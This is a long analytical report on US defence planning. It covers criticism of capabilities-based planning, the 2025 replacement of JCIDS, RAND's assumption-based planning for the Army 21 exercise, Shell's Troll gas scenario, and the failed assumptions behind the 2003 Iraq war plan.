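### Back to named enemies

Many critics of capabilities-based planning objected to it because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Supporters of the ground forces said that Rumsfeld's approach had favoured advanced weapons for future conflicts, especially the F-22 fighter, over soldiers in the wars already under way. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer whom Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted in 2009, compared the Pentagon to someone who buys flood insurance while his hilltop house is on fire. General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, suspected that the public was less willing to pay for defence when officials couldn't say whom it was against.

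Gates agreed with much of this. By 2009 the Pentagon was again relying heavily on scenarios about particular countries. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, and the Air Force was shifting towards drones and other aircraft suited to smaller wars. In the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon went further and named China and Russia as its main long-term competitors.

Colonel Michael Pietrucha published the fullest criticism of capabilities-based planning in USNI News in 2015. He argued that the Pentagon had stopped studying real opponents, with their own geography, allies and ways of fighting, and was preparing for a contest between collections of weapons "on a flat, featureless Earth". As a result, he wrote, it had stopped developing strategy.

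His best example is a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been very useful in a European war in 1990, because NATO had plenty of airfields, many of them hardened against attack. In a war with China, the distances are far greater. Pietrucha says Okinawa is the only viable base for short-range fighters, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. A long-range bomber looks like the better purchase for that war, but a planner who doesn't consider where the war will be fought would miss this.

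This is a strong objection to the wording of the 2001 review, which played down who the adversary might be and where a war might occur. It is much weaker against Davis, who had objected to scenarios that assume good bases close to the front. An analyst who varied distance and access to bases would discover the fighter's problem, which an analyst who planned only for Europe in 1990 would miss.

Pietrucha also lists opponents whom the United States failed to deter after 2001, among them al-Qaeda, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. The list proves little without a comparison to the period before 2001, because deterrence also failed when the Pentagon planned against named threats, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. He also observes that the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War and Afghanistan all began with a surprise for the United States. He takes this as a reason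 to prepare for specific enemies, and names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the only countries worth considering. But Afghanistan, Vietnam and Iraq are not among those four, so the same history is also a reason to consider other countries.

Another complaint is that capabilities-based planning gives no basis for deciding how large the armed forces should be. Planners can add up the divisions and aircraft needed to fight North Korea and Iraq at the same time, but they have no obvious place to stop when the country must be ready for "a wide range of challenges". CSIS cites one critic, Tony Balasevicius, who wanted to return to threat-based planning for its "clear and identifiable benchmarks".

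Davis answers that forces able to pass all his test scenarios would be large enough. His example scenarios range from defeating a rogue state to winning two wars at once. This works, but whether to prepare for two wars rather than one or three is a political decision that can't be settled by either capabilities-based or threat-based planning. The decision is less obvious in threat-based planning because the plans name specific enemies.

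Both camps cite the 1991 victory over Iraq as evidence for their approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that nobody mentioned Iraq as a possible threat at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as Defense Secretary in March 1989. Less than two years later, Cheney was overseeing a war against Iraq, fought with stealth aircraft and other weapons that the Pentagon had begun developing in the late 1970s. The magazine took this as evidence of the value of leaving one's successors broadly useful capabilities. Pietrucha credits the same victory to AirLand Battle, an Army doctrine designed specifically to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe.

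The history seems to support a narrower conclusion than either of theirs. Forces built to fight one very demanding enemy were good against a weaker one that fought in a similar way, but less well suited to insurgents, who fought differently.

CSIS considers the debate a distraction from the harder question of how to divide money between weaknesses planners can already see and needs that may arise later. It blames the confusion partly on an "extraordinarily poor description" of the method in the 2001 review, and thinks the term can't be salvaged. Naming an enemy doesn't settle how to divide the money, because a planner who expects a war with China still has to ask how much warning there will be, which allies will open their bases, and whether the fighting will last a week or two years.

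### The end of JCIDS

JCIDS survived for many years after enthusiasm for capabilities-based planning faded. On 20 August 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle JCIDS. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the order dated 7 November and issued under the office's new name, requires the oversight council to stop approving the services' requirements as far as the law allows. The services become responsible for their own. The order gives the Joint Staff 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS manuals, and 15 days to decide on any of the few documents that still need joint approval by law.

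The order also changed the council's job and created three new arrangements around it:

| Body or fund | Task |
|---|---|
| Joint Requirements Oversight Council | Rank the joint force's most important operational problems every year |
| Mission Engineering and Integration Activity | Analyse those problems, work with companies and run experiments on possible solutions |
| Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board | Select problems for analysis and recommend what to fund, start or cancel |
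| Joint Acceleration Reserve | Hold back part of the defence budget, from fiscal year 2027, to pay for the chosen solutions |

When the Pentagon closed JCIDS, the main process it had created for capabilities-based planning, it adopted two features of Davis's method that JCIDS had lacked. The council now starts with operational problems, much like Davis's "operational challenges", and the board considers needs and money together. The board also has a fund to draw on and can, as an exception, recommend changing or ending a single service's programme.

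Most of the experts Breaking Defense contacted welcomed the change. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space acquisition official, argued that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS. That may show that JCIDS was harmful, but the exempt programmes could also have succeeded because they were unusually urgent and had powerful supporters, which would help explain why they got exemptions.

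Others worried about what the services would do without supervision. An unnamed service official said the council had at least let the rest of the military see what each service was building. The official gave the example of an Army that buys small drones for the Pacific, where commanders need aircraft that can cover vast distances. Pietrucha made a similar complaint about short-range fighters, but he was attacking the thinking behind the process that the official defended.

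Congressional officials said the requirements process took 800 days and hoped that a House proposal similar to this reform would cut it to about five months, saving roughly 650 days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, reports that a new weapon system takes an average of 12 years to deliver. Most of that time is spent outside the requirements process. If the 12 years include the whole process, a reform that met the five-month target would shorten them by about 15 per cent.

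In the same review, GAO found that weaknesses in the traditional policies had contributed to the Pentagon spending billions of dollars on capabilities that did not consistently meet troops' needs or arrive when needed. GAO then compared each service's planned reforms with the practices of leading companies. The plans gave interested parties a say in decisions, but did not fully adopt iterative development or give managers enough power to make trade-offs across related programmes. This was partly because the services hesitated to hand over that power, and partly because requirements, budgets and acquisition were difficult to join after decades of being run separately.

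The commanders' position may not have improved much either. Tran (2026), in *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, makes almost the same complaint as Rumsfeld did in 2002. Tran reports that commanders still depend on other people's processes to meet their joint needs, and often get solutions built around one service, with integration as an afterthought. The paper recommends giving a commander authority over the priorities and resources for a joint problem in that commander's region.

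### Was the idea at fault?

Canada offers a partial comparison. Its military adopted capabilities-based planning in June 2000, more than a year before the Pentagon, and worked on it with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Canadian planners saw no major direct military threat to their country. They expected many small and varied operations, had a limited budget and needed to replace ageing equipment. The method should suit a country in that position if it suits any.

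Canada had made poor progress by 2005. Its design called for teams to assess capabilities in five areas, such as command and control or sustaining forces in the field. According to Moody, a Canadian officer who studied the effort that year, only two of the five teams existed, and they were using different approaches. The scenarios and task lists lacked measures of performance, so planners had no firm standard for judging the forces. Moody called the steps "tentative, incomplete and developmental". He attributed the problems partly to a shortage of permanent staff and a culture in which people put the needs of their own service first.

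Canada's experience makes it harder to blame the Pentagon's problems on its size or on Rumsfeld. But Canada had not fully put the method into practice in 2005, so its experience doesn't show what happens once a country does.

Some of the failures described above clearly came from the implementation. Davis's method did not require the Pentagon to use slow simulations that discouraged variation, or to approve requirements separately from budgets, and he had argued against both. JCIDS hardly considered a wide range of challenges, so its failures don't prove that planners should avoid doing so.

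Other difficulties are inherent in the method. Planning for a broader range of cases always takes more analysis, and equipment that serves many missions will always be hard to value. The method also needs someone with the authority to move money from one organisation to another. McNamara had that authority and used it, but the joint bodies of the JCIDS era mostly did not. If large organisations rarely grant such authority, the method has a serious weakness even when its analysis is sound.

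We can't tell from the record how much each of these mattered. No comparable department kept threat-based planning after 2001 and fought the same wars, and the Pentagon never combined exploratory analysis with joint control of a large budget. A department that planned against named threats might have been just as slow to buy the vehicles needed against the bombs in Iraq, so that delay doesn't settle the matter. The new reserve fund may provide better evidence. If the board uses it to buy things that no service would have bought by itself, and commanders turn out to need them, there will be a stronger case for blaming the implementation. If the services negotiate their usual shares of it, the problem probably lies in what the method requires of them.

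## How assumption-based planning works: the US Army's plan for 30 years ahead

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, well before the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning. In 1987 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command was running an exercise called Army 21 to work out how the Army should fight 30 years later. Dewar and a RAND colleague, Morlie Levin, devised a new approach for it. In 1993 Dewar, Levin, Carl Builder and William Hix published a general version of the method, with Army 21 as the main example.

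### Why RAND stopped extrapolating trends

The Army's planners had collected data on trends, extended the trends into the future, combined the important ones into a "most likely" world, and planned for that world and a few variations on it. *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988) had already suggested that the Army project its needs over the next 10 to 15 years from its existing doctrine, and separately compare several speculative visions of war 30 to 40 years ahead.

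Dewar's team argued that trends are a good foundation for planning when the most likely world has about a 50 per cent chance or more of occurring. Over 30 years the chance is usually much smaller. If a projected world depends on ten independent trends, each with a 90 per cent chance of continuing, the chance that all ten continue is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty trends it falls to 12 per cent. The projected world may still be more likely than any other, but a different one will probably occur. The team thought a business could often accept such odds for a large pay-off, but a country planning its defence could not.

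They also rejected the common remedy of planning for one worst-case world that contains every known threat. If one threat disappears, planners can't tell which parts of the plan they no longer need, because they never recorded which threat each part was for. Assumption-based planning instead ties each action to a particular assumption.

Two years after the work began, the Berlin Wall fell. For most of the previous 40 years, the Army had known it was planning for a war with the Soviet Union and had argued about how to win it. Now it was unsure of the goal as well. Dewar's team considered their method most useful in that situation, and thought simpler tools would do for next month's plans. They still accepted trend lines as a source of ideas about possible futures, provided that nobody treated them as predictions.

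### Step 1: find the assumptions

The first step requires a plan to examine, and the team chose a September 1990 draft called AirLand Battle-Future, which described how the Army would fight about 15 years later. They did not use the Army's then-current field manual because events in eastern Europe had made it out of date, and people find it hard to think seriously about assumptions that have already failed.

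The researchers read the draft and its supporting documents, interviewed the officers who had written it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit.

The team looked for implicit assumptions by taking statements about what the Army would do and asking what would have to be true of the world for those actions to make sense. Statements that reflect a choice are the most useful. For example, "We will stress offensive operations" suggests that the writers expect something about future wars to favour the attacker. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals very little, because every army wants good soldiers.

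A plan that avoids choices has few assumptions to find. The team learned this when they tried the method on an Army list that ranked every useful modernisation project without regard to cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be interesting. Once officials cut the list to fit a budget, it reflected a much narrower view of the future, and the team considered it ready for the method.

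Most of a plan's assumptions don't need further work. The team kept those whose failure would force significant changes in the plan, which they called "important" in 1993 and Dewar later renamed "load-bearing". The older term could be confusing. For example, one of the 23 assumptions was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This mattered, and the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for it. But if the Army had to fight alone, it would operate in the same way, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The plan did rely on hitting the enemy from a long distance, so if American long-range weapons turned out not to work well in battle, the Army would need a different plan.

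The test's result depends on how planners word the assumption. An army may be able to fight without allied troops but not without foreign ports and airfields. A planner who wrote down only "we will fight alongside allies" could judge that harmless and miss the dangerous assumption that allies will let the army use their bases.

The team published nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample. Looking back, they judged that only the ones in the sample that the Army's writers had left unstated were arguably load-bearing, meaning that the plan depended on them. One of these was that no enemy would have better long-range weapons.

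### Step 2: ask what could break them

The researchers next used a Delphi exercise to list things that could plausibly happen in 25 to 30 years. RAND had invented this technique to collect expert opinion in rounds without letting one forceful person dominate. To stop the experts from extrapolating current events, the exercise began with the premise "You have been asleep for the last 30 years."

The sleeper knows only that there has been no major nuclear war, and must guess the Army's roles, its missions and how it fights. Before guessing, the sleeper may ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none of which may depend on the answer to another. The researchers were interested in the questions rather than the guesses. Someone who asks whether the United Nations has a strong army evidently thinks that it might, and that the answer would matter to the US Army.

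Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished it. In the first round they wrote their questions independently. In the second they saw everyone's questions and wrote a new set of ten. In the third they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the way the Army would fight.

All the participants worked at RAND, although almost half were serving Army officers on assignment there. That is a narrow group for imagining the world in 30 years, and the team itself advised that people from outside an organisation may be better at this step than insiders. Matching the experts' questions to the assumptions also relied on judgment. The people who had run the exercise and those who had identified the assumptions did this through discussion, and the team admitted that it had no systematic procedure.

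They took four pairs forward:

| Assumption | Change that could break it |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | The United States stops acting as the world's policeman, perhaps because the United Nations has the forces to do it |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | A rival military power emerges, such as Russia, a rearmed Japan or Brazil |
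| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most of what the Army does | The Army takes on more missions at home, or intervenes to protect the environment |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | Someone makes a breakthrough in weapons, propulsion or transport |

If there are too many pairs to study, planners can drop those with the lowest risk, meaning importance multiplied by probability. Dewar's team advised doing this reluctantly and only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. To show the danger, they cited the old assumption that the Army would keep large forces in Europe, which could have failed in at least five ways. The Soviet threat could disappear, an enemy could overrun Europe, the Europeans could ask the Army to leave, American voters could demand a withdrawal, or the United States could disband its army. The Soviet threat did disappear, although planners would not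 have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

### Step 3: choose signposts

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. It must be unambiguous, so that people who see it agree on what it means, and genuine, so that an opponent can't easily fake it.

The Command held a three-day workshop at which officers and researchers developed four imaginary worlds, one for each failed assumption. Signposts for the failure of long-range weapons were fairly easy to find. A foreign country might demonstrate a way to defeat precision guidance or stealth, then field it and later sell it. Because the usual delay between demonstrating a weapon and fielding it is reasonably well known, the first signpost would give the Army a rough timetable. But technical signposts are easier to fake than political ones, and they don't always appear in time.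 In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, the effectiveness of the new anti-tank weapons came as a surprise on the battlefield.

In the world where the United Nations took over as policeman, the signposts were unlikely to be faked, because nobody would have a reason to stage a UN intervention, but they were ambiguous. A single UN intervention in a conflict that the United States would once have handled could be an exception. The team thought even seven interventions in the next seven conflicts would not settle it. When the UN sent troops to Croatia in the early 1990s, the team counted this as weak evidence, because the fighting there was internal. The workshop also considered signs that the Army was turning towards problems at home, such as a failing economy, violent unrest or a debate about national service. Despite a concerted effort, the participants couldn't find any single incident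 that would clearly signal the change.

Dewar's team suggested tallying events for and against the assumption, and using judgment to decide when the balance had shifted. This is reasonable, but it loses much of a signpost's usefulness. Planners choose signposts in advance to avoid arguing about what an event means after it happens, when some of them will have budgets and careers that depend on the answer. Planners who rely on a tally should at least write down beforehand how many events, and of what kind, would make them act.

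### Steps 4 and 5: shape and hedge

Shaping actions are meant to prevent an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome. To keep long-range weapons effective, the workshop recommended research on how an enemy might defeat them and how to overcome those defences. The team acknowledged that this was fairly obvious, but the recommendation linked a line in the research budget to the Army's way of fighting, so an official who cut the research would know that the cut could also affect how the Army fought. The participants had much more trouble finding shaping actions for the world in which the UN became the policeman, because the Army controlled so little of it.

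Hedging actions prepare an organisation in case an assumption fails. To find them, planners write a new plan for an imagined future in which the assumption has failed, and ask which parts of that plan they would need to begin now. The team preferred to describe these futures in vivid stories because people engage with them more readily than with a sentence such as "assumption 7 is false".

In the workshop's story of the UN as policeman, American influence fades because of budget pressure and declining industrial competitiveness. The UN still calls on the US Navy and Air Force, but regional armies do the fighting on land. The participants divided the US Army in this world into three parts. A combat force of three to five divisions could go abroad, a large body of reservists would help with domestic problems and training, and some full-time soldiers would train and maintain the National Guard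 and Reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The participants preferred this world to the existing one, so they looked for shaping actions that would bring it about.

Shaping and hedging can interfere with each other. The team compared the problem to meeting a wild animal. The best way to prevent an attack is to stand still and look fierce, but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. An organisation may therefore have to hedge in secret, or delay hedging until its shaping actions are clearly failing.

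Planners also have to limit how many worlds they build. With M pairs there are 2ᴹ − 1 combinations of failures. The Army's four pairs make 15, and 23 pairs would make more than eight million. The team's rule was to examine one failure at a time unless they had a clear reason to combine them, which reduced the Army's work to four worlds.

Davis's exploratory analysis of the armoured invasion avoided that restriction, but nobody had a model of world politics in 2020 that would have allowed the same kind of analysis for Army 21. Examining failures separately is a problem when they share a cause. A rival power strong enough to end American parity would also be the country most likely to develop defences against American long-range weapons, so the second and fourth assumptions could easily fail together.

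### When to act

No organisation has the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once. For each action, Dewar's team asked whether there would be a warning that the related assumption was failing. If there would be, planners can wait, provided the warning would leave enough time to complete the action. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if the action would still be useful when started after the failure. In all other cases, they should consider acting now.

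Suppose the river city from the first section has upstream gauges that give two days' notice of a flood, and it can assemble its buses in twelve hours. It can leave the buses in normal service until the gauges show the river rising. But a storm may cut the power without notice, and a generator might take six weeks to arrive, so the city should buy one in advance.

For longer plans, the latest safe starting date is the earliest plausible date of failure minus the time the action takes. If an assumption should hold for at least 25 years and the response takes eight, planners can wait 17 years. If another should hold for 20 years and the response takes 20, they need to start today. If no signpost has appeared by the starting date, the team advised planners to begin anyway, and to budget the money for that year well in advance.

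The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of the earliest date an assumption could fail, which comes from expert judgment. In 1985, few experts would have said that the Soviet Union could be gone within seven years. A planner who trusted the prevailing view would have waited too long, even while following the rule correctly.

### Shell and the "Greening of Russia"

Dewar's team took their main business example from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to produce gas from Norway's Troll field. The investment was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay as high as they had been for nearly ten years. Prices were high partly because European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of the market. If relations with the Soviet Union improved,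 the Europeans might drop the limit and cheap Soviet gas could undercut Troll.

Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. As signposts, they identified people who might lead such a change, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This signpost did better on both tests than the UN ones, because an appointment is unambiguous and a government is unlikely to choose its chief economic adviser to mislead Shell.

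Shell hedged by working harder to reduce the cost of the platform. It also avoided investing too much in new oil fields and refused to buy other oil companies at the high prices its rivals were paying. When oil prices collapsed, Shell was able to buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It had also begun designing a system for trading oil as a commodity, which normally takes years, and had it running by the collapse.

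The team's example of a shaping action is less convincing. Shell began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price. This could not stop the price of oil from falling, but it would leave Shell better off if the price did fall, so by the team's own definition it is a hedge.

Shell built the Troll platform. Eide describes in *Americans look to Norwegian gas* how the Reagan administration wanted Norway to develop Troll faster so that Europe would buy less Soviet gas. Norway declined to hurry, partly because energy prices were already falling. The companies agreed to sell the gas in 1986 and towed the platform into place in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The scenario seems to have had more effect on how carefully Shell invested in Troll than on whether it invested.

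The story is weak evidence for assumption-based planning. Shell's planners used their own, less formal method. The account comes from someone who led that work, and as Dewar's team noted, he gave no details of what Shell did when the Soviet reforms began. Norwegian officials were also worried about prices, so a careful company might have made some of the same decisions without the scenario.

### What changed by 2002

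In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, a later concept for how the Army would fight. The concept was unfinished, so the researchers couldn't always tell which assumptions led to which actions. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) added a step they called "rationalization", in which they took the concept apart and tried to rebuild it as a series of statements in the form "the world will be like this, therefore the Army will do that".

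*Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* describes how Dewar, Isaacson and Leed looked for the assumptions behind the Army's plan. They searched the main document for the word "will", which appeared more than 470 times, sorted the results into claims about the world and plans for the Army, and matched the claims to the plans. The unmatched items were the most useful. A plan with no matching claim pointed to an assumption the document's writers had not stated. For example, the Army planned better measures to stop its soldiers from shooting each other, which suggested that it expected friend and foe to become harder to tell apart. Where a claim had no matching plan, it pointed to a decision nobody had made. The document included a prediction that "operations other than war", a category that includes peacekeeping, would need a lot of people, but no explanation of where the Army would find them.

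Dewar included this technique in his 2002 book, along with a classification of assumptions, advice on how to avoid hedging too little, and a way to develop hedges without scenarios. He wrote that the fundamentals had changed little in recent applications.

The book defines the method's purpose more narrowly. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2002) says that the method is not useful for planning from scratch because it leaves out the world in which no assumption fails. Planners often consider that world the most likely, and they need a plan for it. Dewar left it out deliberately because he saw it as a distraction from thinking about uncertainty, and he also wanted to avoid overselling the method. So someone has to write the plan first, whether for an army or for AI safety. Planners can then use the method to find the plan's weaknesses, but not to tell whether a completely different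 plan would have been better. Dewar did see some use for the method during planning, and for a looser habit of paying attention to assumptions, which he called Assumption-Based Thinking.

### The four assumptions, 30 years later

Dewar and Levin (1992), in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*, asked their experts about changes over the next 25 to 30 years. Counting from the September 1990 draft, that period ended between 2015 and 2020. The verdicts below were made for this report, not by RAND, and they involve a good deal of judgment.

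The assumption about the Army's role in the world held true. The Army fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and was still the leading Western land force at the end of the period. The UN deployed many more peacekeepers than it had in 1990, but its member states supplied them, and it did not replace the United States.

The assumption of rough parity also held, though less securely by the end. In 2002 Dewar thought the American lead in long-range weapons had become safer and "somewhat less relevant". By 2018 the Pentagon was naming China and Russia as its main competitors, and Chinese missiles threatened the American bases nearest to China. The experts had been right to worry about a new rival, but the examples given were Russia, Japan and Brazil, not China.

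The assumption that AirLand Battle-Future would cover most of the Army's operations failed for a reason the experts had not identified. The Army did help at home, for instance after Hurricane Katrina, but for years its main work was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2006, during both wars, it had to publish a new counterinsurgency manual with the Marine Corps.

The later test of Force XXI came much closer. The researchers sent 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions to 36 Army planning units, and 30 replied. The planners doubted that the Army could always force an enemy to fight, that its operations would always have clear objectives achievable by classical military means, or that technology could replace soldiers in operations other than war. Several years before the invasion of Iraq, Dewar and colleagues concluded that operations other than war were the concept's greatest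 weakness, but they said the Army already knew about the problem. They carried out only the first two steps and left the signposts, shaping actions and hedges to the Army's planners.

The assumption about long-range weapons held until 2020, mostly against enemies who had little defence against them. Soon afterwards, Russian jamming in Ukraine made some American satellite-guided weapons much less accurate. The workshop had correctly named defences against precision guidance as a signpost, although the experts were wrong about breakthroughs in propulsion and transport.

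One of the four assumptions clearly failed, and two others had weakened by the end of the period or just after it. The exercise was more useful for identifying what the plan depended on than for predicting how the plan would fail.

Hindsight makes this scoring easier than it should be. In 1990 China's economy was about the size of Brazil's at market exchange rates, so its omission was less obvious then than it is now. Phrases such as "primary role" and "rough parity" are vague enough to allow different verdicts. Some verdicts also depend on the end date, and someone scoring in 2000 would probably have said that all four assumptions were holding. The team's decision to set aside the other 19 assumptions on the list should be scored too.

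Dewar's team would object that they were not trying to predict anything. A hedge can work even if planners get the cause wrong, as long as they prepare for the right tasks. A generator is useful whether a storm or a fire cuts the power. But the tasks in Iraq were also different. An Army that had prepared to clean up after environmental disasters would have had more engineers and medical staff to send, but it would still have had to learn how to fight an insurgency.

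## Do assumption checks work? Iraq and the intelligence agencies

The US invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is one of the best-documented cases of a plan that failed because its assumptions were wrong. Major combat lasted about three weeks, but American forces had prepared for the wrong aftermath. The intelligence agencies had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons, and afterwards they trained many more analysts to question assumptions systematically. Researchers have since studied whether this questioning helps.

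### The war plan's assumptions

RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), a study for the US Army, identifies five assumptions that senior officials made about Iraq after Saddam Hussein's fall.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fighting would end decisively, and Iraqi police and soldiers would keep order | Police and army units dispersed, looting spread, and an insurgency began almost immediately |
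| Iraqis would welcome US forces as liberators | The expected welcome and support did not materialise |
| Ministries would keep working without their top officials | The ministries lacked the people and resources to run the country |
| More than a million people might flee, and many would go hungry | Few people needed emergency relief |
| Infrastructure would need only minor repairs | Looting added to years of decay, and in early May 2003 power stations produced a third of the previous year's output |

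Officials had made detailed plans for only one of these problems, the humanitarian emergency, and it never arose.

Because they expected Iraqis to keep order, officials hoped to cut the US force to between 30,000 and 40,000 troops by the autumn of 2003. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) published military briefing slides from August 2002 that projected a force of 5,000 by December 2006. The actual number that month was about 140,000, according to Salon (2007). The Congressional Research Service (2006) put American military deaths at 2,242 by 16 January 2006, and many more Iraqis had died. The assumptions were only part of the cause, because the occupation authorities also made harmful decisions after the invasion, such as disbanding the Iraqi army.

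Some of the failed assumptions mattered far more than others. Hammes (2010), in *Assumptions*, points out that planners expected a force of Iraqi exiles to help with security. They were wrong, but the force had fewer than 1,000 members, so this made little difference. They also expected Iraqi officials and police to stay at their posts. When that assumption failed, the coalition had hundreds of thousands of jobs to fill. In Dewar's terms, only the assumption about officials and police was load-bearing.

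General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, assumed that Iraq's government would survive without Saddam. His predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, had assumed it would collapse, and wanted 380,000 troops to provide security and services. Hammes concludes that this one assumption greatly changed the war plan. But Battle and Blanton write that Rumsfeld had been pressing Franks for a smaller force. The optimistic assumption may have appealed partly because it justified the force Rumsfeld already wanted.

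### Warnings before the war

Several people inside the government had questioned these assumptions in advance. *Reconstructing Iraq* (Crane and Terrill, 2003), a US Army War College study published a month before the invasion, warned that religious, ethnic and tribal divisions could lead to civil war, that sanctions had crippled the economy, and that violent resistance would become more likely the longer US forces stayed. It also listed 135 tasks involved in rebuilding the state and specified whether soldiers or civilians should do each one at each stage of the occupation.

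Crane and Terrill took some of their lessons from the aftermath of the 1989 invasion of Panama, an operation Davis had praised as a model of combining forces from different services. Looting spread through the country, and the plan had assigned a single battalion of military police to guard convoys and important buildings, run a detention centre, and stand ready to restore order.

In 1999 Zinni had organised a war game about Iraq, called Desert Crossing, in which the country was still in disorder even with 400,000 troops there. As of November 2006, the United States had never had more than 160,000 troops in Iraq, according to *US Military Had Different Strategy Ahead Of Iraq War* (Kniazkov, 2006). In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that the occupation would need "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy,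 told a House committee it was "hard to conceive" that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war.

The warnings that came true are easy to pick out in hindsight. RAND considers the officials' assumptions no less reasonable than various gloomier ones, and the warning of a humanitarian emergency, which officials took seriously, turned out to be wrong. But a planner using Dewar's method would not have had to decide whether Shinseki or Wolfowitz was right, because their public disagreement was good evidence that the assumption about troop numbers was vulnerable.

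### Finding assumptions or acting on them?

Planners had already identified many of the assumptions. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, prepared slides to brief the president, Rumsfeld and other senior officials. One of the August 2002 slides was headed "Key Planning Assumptions". It included the assumptions that a credible provisional government would exist before the invasion, that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight, and that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

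The planners had not prepared for these assumptions to fail. In a history of the invasion that Hammes quotes, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor write that there was "no discussion of a fallback plan" in case Iraqi forces did not provide security.

The plan didn't fit its own assumption that Iraq had the weapons. Gordon and Trainor note that the United States sent far too few troops to secure the hundreds of suspected weapons sites or Iraq's long borders. If the weapons had existed, terrorists might have been able to take them out of the country. Dewar and his colleagues could probably have found this problem by matching claims to plans, as they had with Force XXI.

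Other assumptions were harder to see because they were about what another organisation would do. Senior civilians assumed that the aftermath would take little effort, while military commanders assumed that civilians would handle it. Franks later wrote that his message to officials in Washington had been "You pay attention to the day after".

Observers at a military exercise in December 2002 noticed this gap as well. They reported that the war plans lacked detail about the postwar period, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a new task force to supply it. The task force started late, important people at Central Command outranked the one-star general who led it, and it disbanded by the end of March. At a February meeting, all the agencies involved in reconstruction found that nobody had settled who would provide security after the war.

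The failure in Iraq was mainly a failure to act. RAND suggests several reasons. Supporters of the war had argued that the aftermath would be manageable, so officials may have treated doubts about it as obstruction once the government had decided to invade. The quick change of government in Afghanistan had also made them optimistic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress was reluctant to challenge the administration on national security.

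Some hedges, such as sending another 100,000 soldiers, would have been expensive, but others would have cost very little. The Army's 3rd Infantry Division reported that because the United States refused to call itself an occupier, commanders did not at first use an occupier's powers, such as imposing curfews. Officials could have drafted orders for an occupation in advance, but they would have had to admit that one might happen.

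In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011) found that US military doctrine required planning assumptions to be valid but offered no method for deciding whether they were. Junior commanders had to treat their superiors' assumptions as true unless there was proof against them, but were also supposed to challenge unrealistic ones. Marshall proposed rating each assumption by how likely it was to be correct, how much the plan depended on it, and how sensitive it was to small changes. Staff would then use the ratings to decide which alternative plans to write first.

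Even an explicit list of doubtful assumptions may not change a decision. Hammes quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account of how the Obama administration's timetable for Afghanistan relied on four "key assumptions". One was that the Afghan army and police could hold what US forces had gained. The administration went ahead even though its own strategy review had not suggested that any of the four was likely. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021.

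RAND's study of Iraq was slow to reach the public too. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, the study dated from 2005 but came out only after press reports and pressure from Congress.

### The key assumptions check

Far fewer people in Washington had disputed another item on the August 2002 slide, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

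The agencies responded by expanding their use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for analyzing intelligence problems in a way that other people can inspect. A 2004 intelligence reform law requires analysts to use them, according to *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, an evaluation of 12 such techniques.

The technique closest to assumption-based planning is the key assumptions check. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), describe a CIA paper from 2014 that was built around one. The analysts' work involved roughly these steps:

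1. State the main judgment and identify the assumptions that support it. The CIA paper had four.
2. Assess the evidence for and against each assumption, and note what information is missing.
3. Look for signs that the assumption used to be correct but no longer is.
4. Work out what would follow if the assumption were wrong.
5. Record how confident analysts are in each assumption, including any dissent, and how much the main judgment depends on it.

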